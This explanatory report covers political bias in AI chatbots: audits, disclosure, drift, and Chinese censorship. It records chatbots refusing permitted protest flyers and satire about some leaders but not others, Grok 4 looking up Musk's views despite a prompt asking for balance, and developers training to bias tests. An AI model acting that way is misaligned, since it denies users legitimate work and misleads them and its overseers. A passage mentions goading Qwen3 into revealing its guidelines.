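A few companies sell alternatives to left-leaning chatbots. xAI advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and Gab, a right-wing social network, says its chatbot Arya has "Christian values and conservative principles". Truth Social, President Trump's network, has a chatbot called Truth Search.

Brookings found Arya the most conservative of the seven chatbots it tested on both quizzes. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined to answer. But when Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's responses differed on 42.5 percent of the questions. Arya also scrambled the answer options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

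The Decoder reports that in the Washington Post's open-ended test in 2026, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, which also used different questions. Gab's training may also have taught Arya to answer quiz questions as a conservative would without changing how it argues in its own words.

Truth Search, which runs on another company's answer engine, Perplexity, fails differently. The visible adjustment is to its sources. It cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative and many barely relevant. When asked about funding for public broadcasting, it cited one article on the subject and others about education, Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party. It still landed on the left in both quizzes, so restricting the citations evidently did little to change its answers, perhaps because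 the model didn't rely on the cited articles to produce them.

Grok moved right on the Political Compass, but on Pew's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal". According to The Decoder, Grok probably learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their outputs. If so, it started with much the same lean as its competitors, and xAI then tried to override that lean with instructions, one topic at a time. Musk can get a particular answer changed, but answers that nobody complains about stay as they were. In July 2025 he called Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation "idiotic", and by the next day it had changed from misinformation to low birth rates.

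Rozado showed with RightwingGPT that a conservative model can be built. But companies can market a chatbot as conservative without fully making it so, as long as customers don't test it. A thoroughly conservative chatbot would give conservatives an alternative, but it wouldn't correct the bias because it would be slanted in the other direction.

Hall sees some appeal in a market of models with different politics, because no single company would then dictate values to everyone. He also worries about people choosing an AI that only tells them what they already believe. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* describes how this could get worse if liberals and conservatives settle on different chatbots and each developer trains its model on its own users' ratings. Two models that start out identical can then drift apart without either company intending it, and each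 will look better to its own users as it becomes more slanted.

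## Disclosure and outside audits

Few users notice a chatbot's slant on their own, so many critics want developers to reveal more about how they build and test their models. A developer can publish the principles it wants the model to follow, its system prompt, or its test results and the code used to produce them. It can also let outsiders examine the model and its training. Each of these measures exposes some sources of slant but leaves others hidden.

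| What outsiders get | Slant it can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for behaviour | A slanted rule | Whether the model follows the rules, and what it picked up from pretraining text, example answers or raters |
| System prompt | A slanted instruction | Anything the model learned in training, and instructions that other parts of the software add |
| Test results and code | A lean in the answers the test covers, whatever its source | Where the lean came from, and leans on other kinds of question |
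| Training data, base models and saved copies | The stage of training where a lean arose | The developer's motives, and any version it keeps closed |

### Published principles

OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, so readers can see which standard of neutrality each developer chose and object to it. OpenAI's bias test depends on the Model Spec. OpenAI wrote the test's examples of ideal answers to illustrate the document's standard of objectivity, and the grader counts a refusal as biased only if the Model Spec gives no valid reason for it.

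But a principle only describes what the developer wants, so someone has to test the models to find out how they behave. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction, yet in tests of its models, readers from both parties saw a left lean in the answers.

Principles that a company keeps private can be worse. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency*, a report from a think tank close to President Trump, recounts how a whistleblower leaked Meta's 200-page internal rules for chatbots to Reuters in August 2025. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Meta deleted those passages only after journalists asked about them. This is a clear case of exposure changing a written rule, though the rule had nothing to do with politics.

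### Published system prompts

According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI and Anthropic published their chatbots' system prompts as of November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major lab still publishing them for its chat products. xAI still listed its collection of Grok prompts as public in September, so he may have thought the collection was outdated.

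xAI's openness paid off early. In February 2025, X users read Grok's prompt and found the line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that the cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the line's effect and said he was glad the company kept its prompts open. After the "white genocide" episode that May, xAI promised to post every prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on each change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

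The resulting archive let the New York Times run an experiment. According to The Decoder, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May, Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt from 6 July, which encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved right, which is harder to attribute to chance than a change in one answer. The reporters changed the prompts and kept the questions the same, so the prompts are the most likely cause. Outsiders couldn't run this test on ChatGPT or Gemini unless OpenAI or Google released their old prompts.

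Published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI had partly blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on a prompt line about offending people, but when Willison searched the published prompt history, the line wasn't there. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the archive could omit instructions that Grok was following.

Grok 4's prompt didn't show that the model would search for Musk's opinions. According to The Decoder, it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Anyone who had read only the prompt would have expected balanced research. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said.

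Anthropic's published prompts are also incomplete, because they leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. If one of those descriptions affected which sources Claude searched for, outsiders wouldn't see it.

### Test results, and access to the training

Anthropic published the questions, grading instructions and code for its even-handedness test. OpenAI published a few sample questions from its own test and a shortened version of the grading instructions, which omits the details of all five faults the grader looks for. Outsiders can therefore rerun Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's.

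Publishing more also gives critics more evidence to use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, but eWeek's *Anthropic*, a summary of the results, adds that the model acknowledged opposing views only 28 percent of the time. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views 31 percent of the time. A model can argue each side equally well when asked without mentioning the other side. Critics who think a good answer always mentions opposing views can use Anthropic's own figures against Claude.

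Finding the source of a model's ideological bias takes more access. Ceron and colleagues could compare OLMo's answers with its training text only because its developer had released the text.

A study of face-analysis software gives a small example of what auditors can learn when companies share their data. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested celebrity-recognition products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, then looked at whom each product counted as a celebrity. Clarifai showed the researchers its whole list of 10,000 names, and 74 percent of the people on it were white. The researchers estimated Microsoft's figure at 37 percent from data the company had released. Amazon disclosed nothing. An accuracy test on famous faces would have missed the difference between Clarifai and Microsoft. The researchers recommend that auditors examine how a company works as well as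 its results, as tax authorities in Australia and Malaysia did when they checked companies' internal procedures. Those companies then paid more of their tax.

### What happened after Gender Shades

The best evidence that naming companies changes their products also comes from face analysis. In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++, in an audit that became known as Gender Shades. The software classified people in photographs of parliamentarians as male or female, and it made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the companies that December and named them publicly in February 2018.

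All three companies released new versions within seven months of getting the paper. A retest in August 2018 also covered Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
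| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group for whom their software had worked worst, and didn't get worse overall for any other group. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The comparison with Kairos and Amazon is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The retest then named Amazon, and by October 2019 Raji and colleagues found that its gap on the same task was only half a point, though they used different photographs.

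IBM's own figures show why outsiders had to do the retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while the outside researchers got 17 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident.

### Why slant is harder to audit

Gender Shades tested systems against known correct answers, so IBM could dispute the confidence thresholds but not whether a particular senator was a woman. Audits of political slant have no such answers to check against, and auditors can disagree even about which models lean most. Rozado ranked an early Grok as the second least biased of 20 chat models and two versions of Google's Gemini as the most biased. American readers later judged the two companies' models in nearly the reverse order, though some of the difference may come from changes in the models.

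Even careful measurement can leave open whether a model is biased. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five versions of chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions on the United States, from −5 to +5. The average was +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. All five ranked the four groups of actions in the same order. Conservatives and liberals could disagree about whether these scores show slant or a fair reading of the record, and Vasilyev doesn't try to decide. He warns that models trained on similar data may share the same errors. One of the models, Claude Opus 5, had also helped him choose the actions.

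Vasilyev's study is more useful for showing another difficulty, that chatbots change without notice. He used the ordinary chat apps and repeated his questions twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 was noticeably more neutral. It normally gave a score of zero to at most 2.5 percent of the actions, but on those days it did so for 8 percent at one setting and 14 percent at another. It went back to normal on release day. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model hadn't changed, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. He picked out the five days after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for doubt, but most of the differences remained when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it.

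Mistral's chatbot changed permanently in the middle of the month. Its scores became milder and its confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale, but users could see only that some menu options had been renamed or were missing.

An auditor who tested Opus 5 on one of the neutral days would have reported a more cautious model than most users got that month. A developer could also dispute an accurate audit by saying, perhaps truthfully, that the model had since changed.

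### Audits by campaign groups

The America First Policy Institute's report got news coverage in April 2026 as evidence of left-wing bias. Matthew Burtell, an analyst at the institute, told Fox News that "what we found was a general ideological bias" across models (*Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*). But the institute didn't test any models for the report, which cites other people's studies and has no test questions, scoring rule or data of its own.

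Those studies vary in quality. The main one found that 23 of 24 models leaned left on 11 political questionnaires, but such questionnaires are a poor way to measure a model's politics. Another found that right-leaning outlets get less than 1 percent of the news citations in AI answers, which means little unless we know how much of the relevant reporting those outlets produce. The institute also says that AI executives deliberately bias their models. Its evidence is an online exchange about tariffs, in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI steer its model toward "better policies" and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". Altman may well have been joking, and the institute doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything.

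Fox News quoted no developer in its story, and no developer is known to have responded to the institute's report, which contained nothing that developers could rerun or dispute. OpenAI did respond to the Washington Post and to Hall, Westwood and Grimmer, who had tested its models and could say what they found.

The institute's recommendations are better than its evidence. It wants Congress to make the largest developers publish their models' intended values and the results of neutrality tests, and to protect whistleblowers, but not to let the government set those values. Academics have reached a similar position. Discover Magazine reports that Buyl and colleagues think enforced neutrality is probably unachievable and suggest that regulators require companies to disclose design choices instead. The institute expects consumers to leave a company that discloses a slant, which seems optimistic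 given how little politics has affected people's choice of chatbot so far. Its other argument, that plaintiffs could use the disclosures to show that a company fell below the industry's normal practice, is more convincing.

Other complaints rest on very little testing. Fox News asked three chatbots for the latest developments about Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate, and reported that they largely ignored a controversy over his remarks. David Bozell, president of the conservative Media Research Center, called this the next phase of media bias. One question about one Democrat can't show bias unless someone also asks about a Republican in a comparable controversy.

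The Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions published a study in July 2026 that compared how AI models respond to requests to criticise different leaders. PBS (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles III but refused to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A test of American party politics would miss this slant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Meta, which is a reason to repeat the comparison, and doing so would be easy.

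An audit with many questions can also give an unclear result. Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's finding that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". A balanced, accurate answer with a poor source would count as a failure, so the 90 percent figure doesn't show how many answers were slanted.

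It also matters who paid for a paper. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) looks like an ordinary review of tests for bias against racial and religious groups. The US Justice Department's foreign-agent registration unit received a copy on 7 August 2026, a day after the institute updated it. People who work for foreign governments or other foreign clients must file with that unit the material they distribute in the United States. The review may still be accurate, but readers would want to know which client it served before relying on its choice of studies.

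### Training to the test

OpenAI says it built its bias evaluation to "test and train" its models. That is a reasonable way to improve a product, but it makes the score weaker evidence, especially because OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the test questions out of training. Anthropic's test questions are public, so anyone can train on them.

Audits of face analysis software suggest what to expect from audits of ideological bias. Afterwards, Microsoft's and Amazon's software also did well on new photographs, so the companies hadn't just fitted it to the old ones. But the improvement may have been limited to telling men from women, the task that made headlines. When Raji and colleagues had the software guess people's ages, the gap between the best and worst groups was about 29 points for both companies. Nobody had measured that gap earlier, so it may have shrunk too, and guessing ages is harder.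 Clarifai, which no one had audited before, had a gap of 19 points in telling men from women.

A developer might similarly correct bias in its model's answers to mirrored requests but not in its search results or long conversations. Keeping some test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but doesn't prevent a fix limited to one kind of task. An auditor would have to change the kind of task each round, which makes the scores harder to compare over time.

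### Proposals for standing monitors

In January 2025, Rozado called for independent platforms that would continuously monitor political bias. Brookings wants the industry to agree on standards for evaluating it. Chara Podimata of MIT helped query twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. Podimata told Fortune (2025) that a study like this should accompany every American election, with election officials and political scientists helping to write the questions.

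Vasilyev reports that Nogueira and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks and saw a small drift to the right, often when a new version came out. They also found sudden jumps in the answers, some of which matched no update that a company had announced. A single audit would have missed both the drift and the jumps. Vasilyev's own study suggests that basic monitoring needn't cost much, since he works independently and used ordinary chat apps.

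A permanent monitor should probably follow Gender Shades in naming many companies at once, warning them before publication, and retesting them later. Naming many companies makes each one worry about how it compares with its rivals. The monitor should test the consumer apps, because unannounced changes reach users there, and run the same questions through the programming interface with a fixed system prompt. If only the app's answers changed, the first things to suspect would be the company's instructions or search tool.

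The hardest part is deciding who runs the monitor. If developers pay, critics will doubt the good scores, and if a government pays, the monitor may start looking for whatever bias that government complains about. It would help to have several funders and to let people from opposing parties choose the questions. They wouldn't have to agree on which answers are neutral if the monitor published the models' answers and let each side score them.

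## Acting against a developer in another country

Courts and regulators have little power over a developer with no office or assets in their country. The developer's own government, China's being the clearest example, may also require the slant that foreigners complain about, so correcting it could break the law at home.

### What Chinese law requires

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image", according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Developers must also use lawful training data, screen out forbidden content and retrain models that produce it. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, they must complete a security assessment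 and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The assessment involves testing the model. Under a standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, developers had to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which had to cover subjects such as China's political system and history. A model that refused to discuss politics would fail, so developers have to teach it acceptable answers as well as refusals.

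The regulator keeps checking after launch. Pan and Xu quote its account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

### Filters and weights

A developer can enforce these rules with a filter in its app or by training the model itself. In January 2025, users saw DeepSeek's app start answering questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replace the text with a notice that the subject was beyond its scope. That was a filter, which doesn't affect anyone who downloads the model's weights (its parameters) and runs them elsewhere. If the developer has trained the model to refuse or to give the official line, every copy does so until someone retrains it.

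Many copies of Chinese models are in use. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen over 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that Qwen was the base for 39 percent of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the first half of 2025. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) puts the number of models derived from Qwen at more than 100,000. People who use one of these products may not know that it runs on a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much American use of such models is hard to track.

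### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of them, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five non-Chinese models, all American, refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan's rate was only 8 percent, so it censored mostly by refusing, while DeepSeek both refused and gave inaccurate answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom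 China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

One possible cause of the gap is that Chinese training text contains little about these events, perhaps partly because of decades of censorship. Pan and Xu checked this by also asking the questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused far less on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes a general lack of ability an unlikely cause. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect. But it also came from a university, and one model isn't enough to establish the rules' effect. Pan and Xu conclude that training data, market demand and technical limits can't fully account for the gap. They suspect that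 Chinese companies restrict answers to comply with the rules, but they say their study doesn't prove it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models by running the weights on its own computers, so DeepSeek's app could not filter the answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models did. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

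CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions, so the results aren't comparable with V3.1's. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, covered capability and cost but not censorship, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's slant has shrunk.

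CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But Alali and colleagues, researchers in Qatar, got a similar result. DeepSeek's answers matched Beijing's position on all five of their questions about China, including those on Xinjiang and the South China Sea, while the other eight models' answers mostly opposed it. All nine models also described American foreign policy as imperialist, so the other eight weren't simply repeating Washington's views.

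This slant is largely separate from left-right slant. American readers rated DeepSeek's models close to neutral on domestic politics, and Barmettler found that a developer's country didn't predict its models' positions on the Swiss questionnaire. A test built around American parties would miss most of what Chinese law requires.

### Endorsement instead of refusal

Newer Chinese models often answer the forbidden questions, but they give the official position. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to current models on behalf of Vals AI, a company that evaluates them. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed Beijing's position. One would expect this from launch tests that penalise refusals. A fall in refusals would look like progress in Pan and Xu's figures,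 but the models may only be giving propaganda where they used to refuse.

The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced, and that in the rest the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

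Chinese models don't all behave alike, though. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations and others. Telling a model it was working for a US company generally reduced its lean toward China, and asking in Chinese increased it. These models can evidently give other answers, so a developer could make an export version that leans less toward China. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) already describes a division between Chinese models for domestic users and those for international users.

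Some of the tests are open to dispute. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning toward China if it agrees with an official position, but an official position could be true. Lin and Sadeghi's *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (2025) treats "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim, although Taiwan's status is a political dispute as well as a factual one. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes how researchers goaded Qwen3 into revealing guidelines to be positive about China's reputation. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, as it was when Gemini "confessed" to Robby Starbuck.

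### American models and repressive governments

Some models from developers outside China protect Xi Jinping's image, though their developers have no duty to do so. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six developers in March 2026. It asked about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the researchers asked about four targets, such as the leader by name or the government in general. They requested a critical protest flyer, a satirical poem, three opinions and two texts involving violence, and repeated every request five times. They sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

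On average, the models refused 14 percent of the requests for flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The results varied widely by model.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
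| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The averages also include Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini. Without those two models, the averages would be about 6 and 26 percent, still 20 points apart. Meta's Llama had a wider gap than either DeepSeek model. Google's two models differed from each other more than Gemini 3 Pro differed from DeepSeek, which suggests that a developer can remove the gap if it wants to.

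The law in the target's country can't fully explain the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but none against Cambodia's king. Taiwan, where speech is free, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, mainly because of the Claude models. The reasons the models gave didn't help explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it couldn't write protest material about any political leader, yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump.

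When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41 percent of the time for each group of places. But the models that answered were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places. Of 232 such answers, 57 percent came with reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of 145 answers about the permissive places. Some of this may be concern for the user's safety, though that is a weaker justification for refusing to write a satirical poem for someone in Australia.

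The Oversight Board warns that its test was small and that it can't identify the cause. It told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals, and developers have since replaced most of the models it tested. Favouritism towards Meta, which funds the board, is an unlikely explanation for the findings because Meta's own model, Llama, did poorly.

One possible cause is the training text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found Chinese state media in a public training dataset and tested its effect. In the main experiment, described in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the researchers trained Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The model had previously seen little or no such material. Nearly 80 percent of the time, the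 retrained model's answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original's. After training on 64,000 items, it described China as democratic.

The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, where 50 percent would mean no difference. A government that controls its press can therefore influence a foreign model without asking its developer for anything. An American developer can at least correct this slant without breaking any Chinese law that applies to it.

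The evidence on Russia is thinner. Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found that Russian, Chinese, Arabic and Western models judged them differently, but this doesn't show whether the Russian state influenced the Russian models' answers. Barmettler cites research on an American product, Google's former chatbot Bard, which refused to answer 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19 percent of those asked in English.

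### What foreign governments and companies can change

Early in 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned DeepSeek from government devices, mostly because of fears about data security. The bans keep officials from using the app, but they don't change the public's access or the model's answers. *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's downloads fell from 171 million to 35 million. The bans covered too few people to explain much of that fall, and DeepSeek also faced new competitors.

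Data-protection law reaches further because it covers everybody's data. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. The companies behind the app replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's regulator had more success, as DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February and resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy. Neither regulator asked DeepSeek to change its model's answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen, and there is no sign that it changed them.

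Governments can also refuse to buy a developer's models. The US defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems, and federal agencies may ask any vendor whether it changed a model to comply with foreign law. But a total exclusion gives the developer no reason to make its models less slanted, since they would be excluded anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee expects cheap Chinese models to spread despite such measures, as Huawei's equipment did among small American phone carriers after a congressional warning in 2012. The committee wants the United States to build a competitive open-weight alternative.

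Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained copy of DeepSeek-R1. The company's experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and it trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity reported that the new model answered such questions fully on a test of more than 1,000 examples and was as good as the original at mathematics and reasoning.

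The company ran that test itself and checked for Chinese censorship, not for a new slant in the other direction. Independent researchers later found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship in its normal form, but refusals in line with the party's position returned when they compressed the model to save memory. Ozerov found that retrained copies of Qwen leaned less toward China than the original but still sometimes lapsed into its positions. A company that deploys a retrained copy should test the exact version it plans to use, in every language its customers speak.

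| Route | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on official devices | Officials' access | The public's access and the model |
| Data-protection order | Access in Italy, the privacy policy in South Korea | The model's answers |
| Purchasing exclusion | The government's own systems | The model, and any reason to improve it |
| Retraining (R1 1776) | One copy | DeepSeek's own model and every other copy |

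None of these routes is known to have changed the political answers of a Chinese developer's own model. Offending the regulator that licenses its service would hurt the developer more than losing its Italian users. Retraining comes closest to a correction, but it changes the answers only for people who choose the retrained copy.

### Complaints about American chatbots abroad

American developers have offices, customers and advertising income in the countries that complain about them, so foreign governments have more leverage over them than over DeepSeek.

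In February 2024, an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts called fascist, but it was more guarded about Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which was a fair reason to complain. The deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, went further and said the answer broke India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem.

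On 1 March the ministry told large platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models in India, and to make sure their models were unbiased and didn't threaten elections. It dropped the demand for permission two weeks later, after technology companies protested. Before then, Google announced that Gemini would no longer answer questions about the Indian election. Google had already planned such limits for elections elsewhere, so India's complaint may not have caused this one. The limits also applied well beyond India, and Barmettler cites a study in which Gemini refused 79 percent of questions during the 2024 European elections. Refusing all such questions is even-handed, but it left Indian voters with less information than before.

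Turkey acted against Grok in July 2025, after it insulted Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. A court in Ankara used the country's internet law to block about 50 of Grok's posts, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. At about the same time, xAI was withdrawing Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction because of its posts praising Hitler, so any improvement in Grok's behavior can't be attributed to the court. Eight months later, in the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast still wrote every critical flyer and poem requested about Turkey's authorities. The order seems to have blocked particular posts in Turkey without making the model avoid criticizing Erdoğan.

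The European Union has no law that requires a chatbot to be politically neutral. Its Digital Services Act does require very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate. In May 2024 the European Commission used the act to demand documents from Microsoft about the AI features in its Bing search engine, which Microsoft could provide without changing any of Bing's answers. When the Commission opened a formal case over Grok in January 2026, the main issue was sexualised images.

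National laws against particular statements have had quicker results. In November 2025, Grok posted a claim in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. The post was gone within days, and Grok gave accurate answers about Auschwitz when the Associated Press tested it. This corrected a false claim, but it isn't evidence about Grok's slant on other subjects.

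Shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data-protection authority gave four chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the profiles of invented voters and compared their advice with that of two established Dutch voting guides. In 56 percent of cases the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. They rarely suggested centre parties, even for voters whose views matched those parties' positions. Like the Danish researchers, the authority found a distortion that an average left-right score would have hidden.

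The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on developers to stop their chatbots from giving it, but didn't fine anyone. The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote, but a developer can argue that it never intended a general chatbot for that purpose. If developers do what the authority asked, their chatbots will refuse to give voting advice, though voters lose little if the refusal sends them to a better guide.

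### Telling a correction from a state's own slant

Governments on every side describe their demands as protection against bias or falsehood, so a better way to judge a demand is to ask whether it would apply equally if the names were swapped. Turkey's law on insulting the president protects one office, and the equivalent protection for an opposition leader is much weaker. China's Article 4 bans harm to one country's image and one political system. A model that obeyed either rule perfectly would be more slanted than before. The Dutch test treated every party alike, so a developer that fixed the problems it found would make its model's advice fairer to all of them.

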